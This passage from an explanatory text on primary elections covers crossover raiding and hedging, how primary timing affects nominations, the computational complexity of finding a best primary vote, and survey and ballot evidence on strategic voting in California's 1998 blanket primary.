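The assumption that voters care only about positions on one line also makes E look weaker than some extremists are. If voters also care about competence, as in Takayama's model, and value E's advantage in competence over N at more than one unit of distance, E beats N in the original example. Outsiders may miss such an advantage because they may pay less attention to candidates they would never normally support.

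### Voters with other motives

Both models leave out much of what a crossover vote may mean to the voter. Hillygus and Treul quote Rush Limbaugh, who asked McCain's supporters to vote for Clinton in 2008, as adding "if they can stomach it". A little distaste is enough to stop a raid, because the expected benefit is tiny in a large primary.

Distaste for voting against one's own preference should reduce raiding more than hedging, since a hedger votes for whichever of the rival party's candidates they dislike less. It also makes some raids more likely to succeed, because party members who feel it may refuse to vote for a compromise candidate even when they expect the raid.

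Voters may also have a practical reason to stay in their own party's primary. Smith and colleagues study parties that reward the groups of voters who support them most. In Cook County, which contains Chicago, the Democratic Party gave ward representatives more votes on its committees if their wards had produced more Democratic votes. Where a party also counts votes in its primaries, voters who cross over could reduce their neighbourhood's influence, even if their own party's contest is not close.

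### Organised raids

The models assume that voters act separately. A voter can raid alone, and Hillygus and Treul report that Mitt Romney admitted to occasionally casting a vote of this general kind when he lived in Massachusetts. But an organiser can tell supporters which candidate to choose and how many votes the raid needs. This matters when a raid with too few voters would fail and one with too many might leave their favourite without enough votes to win their own party's nomination.

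An organiser must also decide how openly to recruit. Limbaugh made his appeal on the radio, where Democrats could hear it and respond. The campaign in *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* sent its message to selected voters, so the rival party's members had less chance to notice. Secrecy matters more for a raid than for a hedge like the 2024 campaign, because party members who learn about a raid can defeat it by uniting behind the candidate the raiders hoped to avoid.

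## When parties choose at the same time and when one chooses first

Voters can respond to the rival party's nomination, or to a raid, only if they know about it in time. The choice between Ames and Boyd, for example, depended on whether the rival party nominated Cole or Dunn. A voter has to guess the rival nominee if both primaries take place on the same day, but knows who it is if the rival party has already voted. How much this knowledge helps depends on who would beat whom in the general election.

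### Four candidates who beat each other in a circle

Cleveland and colleagues give an example in which neither party has a safe choice. The Odd party chooses between *a1* and *a3*, and the Even party between *a2* and *a4*. Each party has one primary voter, who cares only about which party wins the general election and cannot vote in the other party's primary. Four other people, w1 to w4, vote only in the general election. They rank the candidates in the same circular order, but each starts one place after the previous voter.

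| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | *a1* | *a2* | *a3* | *a4* |
| w2 | *a2* | *a3* | *a4* | *a1* |
| w3 | *a3* | *a4* | *a1* | *a2* |
| w4 | *a4* | *a1* | *a2* | *a3* |

In the general election, these four vote for whichever finalist they rank higher. The two primary voters support their own parties' nominees, so their votes cancel out.

| Finalist set | Votes for the Odd nominee | Votes for the Even nominee | Winner |
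|---|---|---|---|
| *a1* and *a2* | w1, w3, w4 | w2 | *a1* |
| *a1* and *a4* | w1 | w2, w3, w4 | *a4* |
| *a3* and *a2* | w3 | w1, w2, w4 | *a2* |
| *a3* and *a4* | w1, w2, w3 | w4 | *a3* |

So *a1* beats *a2*, *a2* beats *a3*, *a3* beats *a4* and *a4* beats *a1*. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

Suppose the parties choose at the same time and nominate *a1* and *a2*. The Even party loses, but would have won with *a4*. Against *a4*, the Odd party would have won with *a3*. Against *a3*, the Even party would have won with *a2*, and against *a2* the Odd party would have won with *a1*, which leads back to the start. Whatever the nominations, the losing party's voter could have won by choosing differently. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, in which each voter picks a particular ballot rather than choosing at random.

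The simultaneous game has a mixed equilibrium, in which voters randomise. Let *q* be the probability that the Odd party nominates *a1*. The Even party then wins with probability *q* if it nominates *a4*, and 1 − *q* if it nominates *a2*. If *q* were 0.6, the Even party's voter could always choose *a4* and win 60% of the time. The two choices give that voter the same chance of winning only when *q* is 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the Odd party's voter, so in equilibrium both voters choose with equal probabilities. Each party wins half the time and each candidate a quarter of the time.

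The two primary voters have no favourites within their parties. If the Odd party's voter slightly preferred *a1* to *a3*, an opponent who expected a sincere vote could nominate *a4* and win every time. The Odd party's voter would sometimes have to vote for *a3* to be unpredictable. That vote would be strategic but not a compromise, because *a3* is no more electable than *a1*. Each beats one possible opponent and loses to the other.

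A close primary can be as hard for outsiders to predict as a coin toss, even though a party with thousands of primary voters does not pick its nominee at random. Polls reduce that uncertainty. If the Even party's voter has a poll that correctly predicts the Odd party's nominee 80% of the time, they can win 80% of the time by choosing the candidate who beats the predicted nominee.

### Why the last party to choose wins

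Suppose the Odd party votes first and everyone sees the result. If it nominates *a1*, the Even party nominates *a4* and wins. If it nominates *a3*, the Even party nominates *a2* and wins. If the Even party votes first, the Odd party wins by nominating *a1* against *a2*, or *a3* against *a4*. The party that votes last is therefore certain to win, whereas each party has a 50% chance when the primaries are simultaneous.

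A voter whose party chooses second may still have to vote for someone other than their favourite. An Odd voter who likes *a1* best can vote sincerely if the Even party has nominated *a2*, but needs to vote for *a3* if the Even party has nominated *a4*.

The order of the primaries can change which party wins only if neither party has a candidate who would beat everyone the other could nominate. This assumes two parties, closed primaries, a known winner for every possible general election, and primary voters who care only about their party winning. A party with such a candidate can nominate them and win whether it votes first, last or at the same time. If neither party has one, every possible nominee would lose to someone in the other party, so the party that votes last can always nominate someone who wins.

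### When the order makes no difference

In the earlier four-voter election, party 1 had an unbeatable candidate, *b*, while *a* could beat only *d*. Suppose v4 alone chooses party 1's nominee, v1 alone chooses party 2's, and v2 and v3 vote only in the general election.

| Order | Reasoning | Nominees | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 first | v4 expects v1 to answer *a* with *c*, which is worth −6 to v4, and gets −4 from *b* | *b* and either *c* or *d* | *b* |
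| Party 2 first | v1 expects v4 to answer *d* with *a*, worth −10 to v1, and *c* with *b*, worth −6 | *b* and *c* | *b* |
| Both at once | v1 has no reason to risk nominating *d*, and v4's best response to *c* is *b* | *b* and *c* | *b* |

These voters care about who wins as well as which party wins, but *b* still takes office in every order.

Elections on a single left-right line tend to work this way. If the electorate has one median voter and people vote for the closer finalist, the candidate closest to that voter beats everyone else. That candidate's party can win whether it votes first, second or at the same time as the other party. A circle like the one in the first example can arise only if there is a second issue, some other disagreement about the candidates, or an unusual combination of ties.

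*Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues, 2025) studies parties that nominate candidates simultaneously and care only about winning. It proves that a pure equilibrium always exists with up to three parties under two conditions. One is that all voters see the candidates in the same order along a line and prefer those nearer their own position. The other is that voters also agree on an order of the parties, with each party's candidates next to one another, though they may disagree about the order within a party. With four parties, an equilibrium may not exist even under these conditions.

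With only two parties, any set of rankings meets the second condition, so a common line is enough. (The paper's introduction says that equilibria can fail with two parties on a line, but this conflicts with the theorem.)

### What waiting is worth

Even when a party has an unbeatable candidate, its members may prefer someone else. By waiting for the other party to choose, they can learn whether it is safe to nominate that person. In the four-voter election, v4 wants to nominate *a* only if party 2 nominates *d*.

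Let *p* be the probability that party 2 nominates *d*, perhaps because v1 votes sincerely. If v4 has to choose at the same time, the average payoff is −4 for *b* and 6*p* − 6 for *a*, so *a* is better when *p* is above 1/3. These are the same averages and threshold as in v4's earlier choice between a compromise vote and a raid. If v4 can wait for party 2's nomination, v4 nominates *a* against *d* and *b* against *c*, and the average payoff is −4(1 − *p*).

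| Chance that party 2 nominates *d* | v4's best average without waiting | v4's average after waiting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | −4.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −4.00 | −3.20 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | −4.00 | −2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | −2.40 | −1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting helps v4 most when v4 would otherwise be undecided between *a* and *b*. It doesn't help if v4 already knows what party 2 will do, as when v1 looks ahead and will therefore nominate *c*. In this election v4 gains from waiting only if party 2's voter might make a mistake, but in the circular example waiting helps even if the opponent makes no mistakes.

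### Plans that depend on earlier results

When primaries take place in sequence, a voter can plan a different ballot for each possible earlier result, such as "vote for *c* if party 1 has nominated *a*, and for *d* if it has nominated *b*." Cleveland and colleagues call this kind of plan a history-dependent strategy.

A game tree shows the choices for two voters. It begins with party 1's primary, in which both voters cast their ballots at the same time. It then branches into separate versions of party 2's primary, depending on whom party 1 nominated. Each path ends with a set of finalists, who go on to the general election.

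If each party has two candidates and voters may also abstain, a voter who can take part in both primaries has three options in each, or nine combinations when the primaries are simultaneous. When party 2 votes second, the voter's choice in its primary can depend on which candidate won party 1's. A plan then needs one choice for party 1's primary and one for party 2's after each of the two possible winners, which makes 27 plans. The number grows quickly as more parties vote in turn, which is one reason sequential primaries are harder to analyse.

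A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms an equilibrium in the whole election and in every part of it that could follow an earlier result, including parts that nobody expects to reach. A voter can look for such an equilibrium by backward induction.

This requirement rules out threats that a voter would not want to carry out. Cleveland and colleagues use a larger version of the circular example to show how such a threat could otherwise work. One party has candidates *a1*, *a3* and *a5*, and the other has *a2*, *a4* and *a6*. An outsider, *a7*, goes straight to the general election and is the candidate both parties' primary voters like least. Six general-election voters have rotating rankings, and five others always vote for *a7*.

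Each party candidate again beats the next one in the circle. For example, if the finalists are *a1* and *a2*, *a1* gets six votes, *a7* five and *a2* two, including the votes of the two primary voters. But if the parties nominate candidates from opposite sides of the circle, such as *a1* and *a4*, each gets four votes and *a7* wins with five.

The paper uses this version, with a circular tie-breaking rule, to show that a pure equilibrium may not exist even when voting in the other party's primary costs nothing. For the threat, suppose instead that the primaries are closed, each party has one primary voter and the Odd party votes first. The Even party's voter likes *a2* best and announces this plan:

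- if the Odd party nominates *a3*, nominate *a2*, who wins;
- if the Odd party nominates *a1*, nominate *a4*, so that *a7* wins;
- if the Odd party nominates *a5*, nominate *a2*, so that *a7* wins.

If the Odd party's voter believes this, their best choice is to nominate *a3* and let *a2* win. Neither voter can then gain by changing only their own strategy, so this is an equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because if the Odd party did nominate *a1*, the Even party's voter would do better by nominating *a6* and winning than by carrying out the threat.

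In the same example, a party may prefer voting first to choosing at the same time. Suppose each primary voter values a win by their own party at 1, a win by the other party at *r* and a win by *a7* at 0, with no favourites within their own party. If the parties choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each picks one of its three candidates at random. Each party and *a7* then win a third of the time, so the expected value to each voter is (1 + *r*)/3. A party that votes first is certain to lose to the other party, which is worth *r* to its voters. This is better for them if *r* is above 1/2. Voters who find the other party tolerable may therefore accept certain defeat to keep *a7* from winning.

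Voting later gives voters this flexibility only if they use what they have learned. Cleveland and colleagues point out that sequential primaries are equivalent to simultaneous ones if voters commit themselves before seeing any results. Someone who posts a ballot for the second primary before the first has finished has committed in this way. A voter who already knows the rival party's nominee also gains nothing from voting on a later day, as is often the case when an incumbent is running for re-election.

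### Countries with a single primary day

Argentina's primary law, *Ley 26.571* (2009), sets all parties' primaries for the second Sunday of August in an election year. Parties must take part even if they have only one list of candidates. When a party has only one list, everyone knows its nominee in advance, and supporters of other parties can respond as if that party had chosen first. Under Argentina's blanket system, they can vote in another party's primary for one office and still vote in their own party's primaries for other offices.

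The law has not been repealed, but Congress suspended the primaries for 2025 through *Ley 27783* (2025), published in the Boletín Oficial. A new suspension before Congress would also last one year, according to M24Digital's *Diputados avanzó con la reforma política y la suspensión de las PASO* (2026). El Litoral reports that parties would then choose their candidates under their own rules by 30 August.

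Without a common primary day, an Argentine party could wait to see its rivals' nominees before choosing its own. But every party would have the same reason to wait, and if they all chose just before the deadline, they would again choose at about the same time. A party might still choose early to give its nominee more time to campaign, a benefit the models above leave out.

Uruguay holds all parties' primaries on the last Sunday of June in an election year, most recently on 30 June 2024 (MDWiki, *2024 Uruguayan presidential primaries*). Parties must hold a primary to compete in the general election, but voting in it is voluntary (Penco 2019, *Internal Elections, First Stage of the Uruguayan Electoral Process*). Voters can cast both a national and a departmental ballot, but both must be for the same party. Someone who crosses over to influence a rival party's presidential nomination therefore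 cannot vote in their own party's departmental contest.

In 2019, 11 of the 15 Uruguayan parties had only one presidential candidate in their primaries. The three largest parties each had at least four, so their supporters still had to guess whom their nominee would face. If no candidate wins more than half of a party's primary votes, or more than 40% with a lead of at least ten points, the party's convention chooses the nominee. Unlike the party's primary voters, the convention delegates can take into account whom other parties nominated in their primaries.

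Chile has a common primary day, but parties can choose whether to use it. Primaries take place only where a party or alliance has registered candidates for them (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, *Ley N°20.640*, 2012). The most recent presidential primary was on 29 June 2025, according to SINIM's official election calendar, *Cronograma elecciones presidenciales y parlamentarias*.

Semanario Local (2025) lists eight parties that took part in that primary as the alliance "Unidad por Chile". Their members could vote, as could independents, including those who supported a party outside the primary. Members of parties that stayed out could not. A party that stayed out could wait for the result before choosing its own candidate, within the legal deadline for registration.

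### American primary dates

Most American states hold both major parties' primaries for Congress and state offices on the same day, so voters may have to choose between a sincere vote and a compromise vote without knowing whom their party's nominee will face.

States sometimes hold the two parties' presidential primaries on different days. In 2024, South Carolina's Democrats voted on 3 February and its Republicans on 24 February, and nobody could vote in both. Democrats who skipped their own party's primary could see its result before deciding whether to vote in the Republican one.

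Each party's presidential contest also lasts several months. *A general framework to quantify the event importance in multi-event contests* (2022) notes that the first states influence later ones by revealing what voters want, while the last states may have no influence because a candidate already has more than half the delegates. This encourages states to move their primaries earlier, which is called front-loading. Voters in a late state may know much more about the other party's likely nominee than early voters did, but have nothing left to decide in their own party.

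When one party's contest ends first, voters in the other party's remaining primaries know whom their nominee will face, as Democrats did in 2008. But where the rules allow it, the first party's supporters can vote in those primaries and reduce the other party's advantage from choosing last.

In the circular example, if the Odd party has nominated *a1*, its supporters could raid the Even party's primary by voting for *a2*, whom *a1* can beat. As with other raids, this is much harder if the Even party's members all unite behind *a4*.

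## How hard it is to compute the best primary vote

The elections so far were small enough to solve by hand. A computer can solve larger ones by trying every ballot and checking who takes office, as in the table of v4's five options. The time this takes depends mainly on how many primaries the voter may enter.

### Trying every ballot

Cleveland and colleagues describe the method for a voter who knows how everyone else will vote in the primaries and how they would vote in any general election. A "ballot" here means the voter's choices in all the primaries together.

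1. Count everyone else's votes in each primary.
2. Take one ballot the voter could cast, add it to those totals and find the finalist set.
3. Look up each other voter's choice among those finalists and count the votes.
4. Find the general-election vote (or abstention) that gives the voter the best result, and subtract the cost of voting.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other primary ballot, and keep the ballot with the highest utility.

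Step 4 saves a lot of work because the voter does not need a plan covering every finalist set. With two parties of five candidates each, there are 25 finalist sets and about 850 billion (3²⁵) such plans.

A voter who can vote in every primary either picks one candidate or abstains in each, so the number of possible ballots is found by adding one to each party's number of candidates and multiplying the results. Two parties with five candidates each give 6 × 6 = 36 ballots. A voter limited to one primary has only 11, one for each of the ten candidates and one for abstaining. The last column of the table assumes a million other voters and a computer that looks up a billion of their choices per second.

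| Parties | Candidates in each | Ballots if limited to one primary | Ballots if free to enter all | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 36 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 2 | 21 | 59,049 | 1 minute |
| 30 | 2 | 61 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6,500 years |

With *n* voters, *p* parties and *m* politicians in total, the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of:

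*np* + (*m* + 1)ᵖ × (*mp* + *nτ*)

Here *τ* is the time to look up one voter's general-election choice. The first term is the time for the count in step 1. The factor (*m* + 1)ᵖ is a loose upper bound on the number of ballots, and the last bracket is the work per ballot. Adding voters or candidates increases the running time only moderately, but each extra party multiplies it.

### Classes of hard problem

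Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Four classes of yes-or-no question matter for primaries.

- **NP** contains questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Can this voter get a utility of at least 5?" is one, because a ballot that achieves it proves the answer.
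- **coNP** contains questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "no" in polynomial time. "Is this an equilibrium?" is one, because a single voter with a better ballot proves that it is not.
- **Σ₂ᴾ**, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", where a computer can quickly check any one choice and reply. Each further level adds another round of choice and reply.
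- **PSPACE** contains questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many games with long sequences of moves belong here, because a computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, it is widely believed but unproved that no such algorithm exists.

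Cleveland and colleagues classify these questions about primaries:

| Question | Class |
|---|---|
| Can a voter get at least a given utility when the other votes are fixed? | NP-complete |
| Are these strategies an equilibrium? | coNP-complete |
| Does a pure equilibrium exist? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| In sequential primaries, can a voter guarantee a given utility whatever the others do? | PSPACE-complete |

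### Turning a logic puzzle into an election

The proof for the first question starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false and clauses that each list three conditions. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets at least one condition in every clause. A small example is:

(*x* or *y* or *z*) and (not-*x* or not-*y* or not-*z*)

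This can be turned into an election in which each variable has a party with two candidates, such as *x* and not-*x*. Two more parties have one candidate each, W and R. We want to find the best vote for one voter, who likes W best. Only this voter votes in the three variable parties' primaries, and so chooses all three nominees.

In the general election, W and R each have three loyal supporters, and our voter also supports W. Each clause adds one voter, who supports the first available candidate on a list:

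- the first clause's voter has the list *x*, *y*, *z*, R;
- the second clause's voter has the list not-*x*, not-*y*, not-*z*, R.

A clause voter turns to R only if the nominees fail to satisfy the clause. Ties go to R.

| Nominees | First clause's voter | Second clause's voter | W | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y*, *z* | *x* | R | 4 | 4 | R, on the tie-break |
| *x*, *y*, not-*z* | *x* | not-*z* | 4 | 3 | W |
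| not-*x*, not-*y*, not-*z* | R | not-*x* | 4 | 4 | R, on the tie-break |

The other five sets of nominees also elect W. So W wins exactly when the nominees our voter chooses satisfy both clauses. The same translation works for any formula if W and R each have one more loyal supporter than there are clauses. An algorithm that always found the best primary vote in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

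The construction also shows why checking an equilibrium is hard. Suppose our voter starts by nominating not-*x*, not-*y* and not-*z*, and nobody else has any reason to change. R wins, but the voter could elect W by switching to *x*, so this is not an equilibrium. If no nominees could satisfy the formula, the voter would have nothing better to do and it would be one. (The published proof needs an exception for formulas that the starting nominees already satisfy, but a computer can quickly test for these.)

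### Does an equilibrium exist?

For the third question, Cleveland and colleagues add the circle of four candidates in which the losing party could always have won with its other nominee. One strategic voter chooses the Odd party's nominee and another chooses the Even party's. The two voters also divide the variable parties between them, so each controls some of the formula's variables.

Each clause now has four voters. If a variable party's nominee satisfies the clause, all four support that nominee. Otherwise they follow the rotating rankings and split 3 to 1 between the Odd and Even nominees. The Odd party has one more loyal supporter than the Even party.

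If the Odd voter can choose values that satisfy every clause whatever the Even voter does, the Odd party wins and neither voter can improve on the result, so this is an equilibrium. If the Odd voter has no such choice, the Even voter can always leave a clause unsatisfied. Whichever party then loses can win by switching its nominee, which reverses the 3–1 split, so no pure equilibrium exists.

This argument works only if the Odd or Even nominee wins the general election. The blocs of loyal supporters suggested in the paper have *r* + 1 and *r* members, where *r* appears to be the number of clauses. They are too small to ensure that win, because the 4*r* clause voters may all support the same variable party's nominee.

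This can make the construction give the wrong answer. One example has four clauses, three of which list both *t* and not-*t*. The Even voter controls all the variables in the fourth clause and can make it false, so there should be no equilibrium. But the 12 voters from the first three clauses always support whichever of *t* and not-*t* is nominated. The Odd nominee can get at most 9 votes (5 loyal supporters, the Odd voter and 3 clause voters) and the Even nominee at most 8. Neither party can win, so neither strategic voter can gain by changing their vote, and an equilibrium exists.

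Blocs of 4*r* + 1 and 4*r* fix the construction. The table shows the totals, including the strategic voters' votes, for a formula with one clause.

| Loyal supporters | Clause voters | Odd | Even | Variable party's nominee | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | satisfied | 3 | 2 | 4 | variable party's nominee |
| 5 and 4 | satisfied | 6 | 5 | 4 | Odd |
| 5 and 4 | split 3–1 for Even | 7 | 8 | 0 | Even |
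| 5 and 4 | split 3–1 for Odd | 9 | 6 | 0 | Odd |

With the larger blocs, the Odd nominee has 4*r* + 2 votes when every clause is satisfied. A variable party's nominee has at most 4*r* votes, or 4*r* + 1 if the Even voter also votes for that nominee. The number of voters still grows in proportion to the number of clauses, so the translation takes polynomial time and the theorem still holds.

### Sequential primaries

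In the two-clause example, suppose an opponent chooses the nominees for the *x* and *y* parties and our voter chooses between *z* and not-*z*. If the *z* party votes last, our voter can always elect W by choosing not-*z* when the opponent has chosen *x* and *y*, and *z* when the opponent has chosen not-*x* and not-*y*. If the primaries are simultaneous, our voter cannot guarantee that W wins, because the opponent may happen to choose the one combination that defeats the voter's choice.

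A longer series of primaries can alternate between the two people many times. At each turn, our voter needs a choice that leaves a good answer to every reply the opponent could make. Cleveland and colleagues use this alternation to prove that deciding whether a voter can guarantee a given result is PSPACE-complete. Their vote totals omit the opponent's general-election vote, but adding one loyal supporter for W offsets it. If the number of primaries is fixed, the problem is in a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy.

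The paper also states that deciding whether a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete, but the printed proof does not establish this. In its construction, one person decides each primary and knows all the earlier results. Backward induction always finds a pure equilibrium in such a game, because the last person has a best option, the person before can anticipate it, and so on back to the first. The answer is therefore yes for every formula. The theorem may still be true when several strategic voters vote at once in a primary, since backward induction can then fail to find a pure equilibrium.

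### Why real primaries are easier

The best-response theorem requires that a voter can vote in an unlimited number of primaries. None of the five main types of primary allows this, since a voter gets at most one primary vote per office. Under that limit, Cleveland and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time for any number of parties. With two parties, it runs in polynomial time even if the voter can vote in both primaries.

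The voter in the proof also decides every variable party's primary alone. In an ordinary plurality primary, one vote can change the nominee only if another candidate is tied with the leader or one vote behind. Suppose a voter can vote in 30 two-candidate primaries, but only three are that close. The voter can then produce only eight different sets of finalists, compared with about a billion if their vote decided all 30 primaries.

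Another condition is that the problem describes the other voters compactly, for instance by ranked lists. With 50 parties of two candidates each, there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets of finalists. If the description of each voter gave a separate choice for every set, the input would be extremely long. Trying every ballot would then count as polynomial time, because running time is measured relative to the length of the input, but the search would be no faster.

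NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computers can solve many practical instances of such problems quickly, including the satisfiability problem used in these proofs. Cleveland and colleagues suggest that complexity could protect elections from some undesirable strategic behaviour, but they accept that real elections may have too few parties and stages for this. In two-party primaries, complexity does not protect against a voter who knows how the others will vote.

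Real ballots can also make a hard problem smaller. *Simpler Than You Think* (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, 2026) analysed 54 of New York City's 2021 Democratic primaries, in which voters ranked the candidates. It made the computation manageable by eliminating some candidates from each problem.

### When parties choose the nominees

Similar results hold for parties that choose their nominees directly. A party might want to know whether its candidate would win whoever the other parties nominated. In *How Hard Is It for a Party to Nominate an Election Winner?*, Faliszewski, Gourvès and colleagues showed that this question is hard to answer under plurality rule but can be answered in polynomial time in some restricted settings. With two parties, a computer can try each possible opponent.

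The difficulty also depends on the voting rule. In *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026) describe the problem as coNP-complete under plurality, even when no party has more than two candidates, but prove that it can be solved in polynomial time under the Borda rule. Borda gives a candidate one point for every opponent a voter ranks lower. Each additional nominee changes the gap between two candidates' scores by an amount that does not depend on the other nominees, so a computer can find the worst case one party at a time. Under plurality, a new nominee may take votes from several candidates, and the number of votes taken from each depends on who else is running.

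Faliszewski and colleagues found that deciding whether parties have a pure equilibrium is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even if everyone votes for the nearest candidate on a left-right line. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if voters agree on the order of the parties and each voter prefers candidates nearer their own position, even when voters disagree about the order within a party. A proposed equilibrium is easy to check in these games because each party has only a short list of alternatives. In the construction of Cleveland and colleagues, a strategic voter chooses nominees for many parties at once, so even checking a proposed equilibrium is hard.

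### What the voter would need to know

A computer can find the best of 11 ballots in a fraction of a second, but the voter must first supply the other primary votes and the winner of each of the 25 possible general elections. A voter who is unsure of these could run the method on many simulated elections and compare the average result for each ballot. Testing all 11 ballots in 1,000 simulations would take only 11,000 runs.

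This would usually fail in a large primary. If the chance of a pivotal vote is 1 in 50,000, a batch of a thousand simulations has only about a 2% chance of containing one. In most batches, all 11 ballots would appear equally good. The voter would do better to use the earlier expected-utility calculation, which treats the chance of a tie separately.

Computing the best primary vote takes a few multiplications, but the answer is only as good as the estimates of electability. A faster computer would not correct errors in those estimates.

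## How many voters vote strategically in primaries, and under which rules

Voters need good estimates of the candidates' chances to gain from a strategic vote, but they can cast one without them. To count strategic votes, researchers have to know how each person ranks the candidates as well as how they voted. Crossover votes, which are cast in another party's primary, are easier to count. Hillygus and Treul cite estimates of crossover voting that range from a handful of voters to 49% of the electorate. But a Democrat who votes in a Republican primary may like one of the Republicans best, and most earlier research concluded that crossover voting was rarely strategic.

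Cherry and Kroll found that strategic voting was generally uncommon in their laboratory primaries, although more open rules produced more of it. In a laboratory, experimenters can set what each result is worth to each participant, so they don't have to guess at preferences. Such experiments can show how people respond to an incentive to vote strategically, but not how many voters in a real primary have that incentive or notice it.

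### California's blanket primary

In 1996 Californians voted to replace their closed primaries with blanket ones. They used the new system in 1998 and 2000, until the Supreme Court ruled in June 2000 that it violated the parties' right of association. Cain and Gerber's *Voting at the Political Fault Line* collects several studies of the 1998 primary that use different evidence and partly disagree.

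Many Californians had a reason to cross over in the 1998 primary. Three Democrats were competing seriously for governor, while Dan Lungren had no serious Republican opponent. In the Senate race, the Democratic incumbent, Barbara Boxer, was safe, and Matt Fong and Darrell Issa were competing for the Republican nomination. In a Los Angeles Times exit poll, 17.5% of voters crossed over for governor and 15% for senator.

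Alvarez and Nagler questioned about 3,000 voters as they left the polls in five districts of the state Assembly. They chose districts where voters had especially good reasons to vote strategically. Voters rated each Assembly candidate from 1 to 10, once for how much they liked the candidate and once for the candidate's chance of winning in November. Alvarez and Nagler then classified a crossover vote as:

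- sincere, if the voter liked the chosen candidate better than anyone in their own party's primary;
- strategic, if the voter liked someone in their own party's primary better;
- a raid, if the vote was strategic and the voter thought that another candidate in the rival primary had a better chance in November.

The table adds up their results for the four districts where the questionnaire listed all the candidates.

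| Type of crossover vote | Voters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 151 | 64% |
| Sincere or strategic (tied ratings) | 54 | 23% |
| Strategic, but not a raid | 11 | 5% |
| Raid | 11 | 5% |
| Impossible to classify | 9 | 4% |

At least 22 of these 236 votes, or 9%, were strategic. If all the doubtful votes were strategic too, the share would be 36%. The true share across California was probably lower, because the researchers picked districts that favoured strategic voting and could classify only people who knew enough to rate every candidate.

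The definition of a raid is also too broad. Suppose a Republican likes a Republican candidate best but votes in the Democratic primary for the Democrat they dislike least, even though another Democrat looks stronger. The exit poll would count this vote as a raid, although it is a hedge.

### What crossover voters did in November

Sides, Cohen and Citrin tested for strategic voting differently, by checking whether crossover voters returned to their own party in the general election. In an October 1998 poll, 248 Republicans remembered voting for a Democrat in the primary for governor. Of these, 157 planned to vote in November for Gray Davis, who had won that primary, and the other 91 planned to vote for their own party's candidate, Lungren.

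Of those 91, 44 had voted for Davis in the primary. They apparently preferred Lungren all along and were hedging. The other 47 had voted for a losing Democrat. Some of them may have liked that Democrat best and Lungren second, so both of their votes would be sincere. Hedgers were therefore between 18% (44 of 248) and 37% (91 of 248) of the Republican crossover voters. The same method gives 17% to 35% for Democrats who crossed over in the Senate race.

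These limits are not firm, because people may have changed their minds between June and October, and a raider would return to their own party just as a hedger would. Recall was also unreliable, since 74% of those who remembered voting in the Republican Senate primary said they had chosen Fong, who got 45%.

Even so, the exit poll and the October poll give similar upper limits: 36% and 37%. If the range for Republicans applied to everyone who crossed over in the governor's race, between 3% and 6% of all voters in that race would have cast strategic crossover votes. This estimate excludes compromise votes within a party.

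Kousser reached a higher estimate in a study of 90 state legislative contests. Because he had only district totals, he used a statistical method to infer how many members of each party had crossed over. On average, he estimated that 24.0% of Republicans crossed over in the primary and 16.9% in November, compared with 21.7% and 11.5% of Democrats. In one Los Angeles district with a hotly contested Democratic primary, an estimated 60% of Republicans crossed over in the primary and 19% in November.

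The fall was steepest where strategic voters had the most reason to cross over. In safe Democratic districts where more Democrats than Republicans were running, each extra percentage point of Republicans in the Democratic primary added only 0.44 points to the nominee's Republican support in November. Where the Republican primary had more candidates and the Democrats were not dominant, the figure was 0.90. Kousser concluded that a considerable number of voters were strategic, since sincere voters would have no reason to care which contest was closer.

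But close contests also attract sincere voters, because they bring more advertising and news coverage. A primary with many candidates gives voters from another party more chances to find one they like, and it also has more losers. Voters whose favourite loses the nomination can sincerely return to their own party in November. So some of the pattern that Kousser attributes to strategy would appear even if nobody had voted strategically.

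### Looking for raids in the ballots

Salvanto and Wattenberg used more than 250,000 absentee ballots from Los Angeles County in 1998 to look for raiding, in which voters cross over to help the other party nominate a weaker candidate for November. The county's computers kept an image of each ballot, marked with the voter's party. In seven districts, an incumbent faced a challenger in their own party's primary, and members of the other party could have raided by voting for the challenger.

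In four of the districts, between 80% and 96% of crossover voters chose the incumbent, a larger share than among the incumbent's own party. A fifth incumbent was unpopular with both groups but did better among crossover voters. The remaining two, both Assembly members, got 41% and 47% of the crossover vote, compared with 56% and 64% from their own party. Salvanto and Wattenberg treat these two as further examples of unpopular incumbents. Gaps of 15 and 17 points would also be consistent with some raiding, but ballots do not record why people voted as they did.

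In the 1998 primary, 33% of ballots combined Democrats and Republicans without any minor-party candidates, close to the 31% in the 1994 general election. Voters have no reason to raid in a general election, so much of the crossover voting in 1998 may have been ordinary ticket-splitting.

Sides, Cohen and Citrin found that only 12% of the Republicans who crossed over for both governor and senator were strong partisans, compared with 44% of those who did not cross over at all. Raiding should produce the opposite pattern, because strong partisans care most about which party wins.

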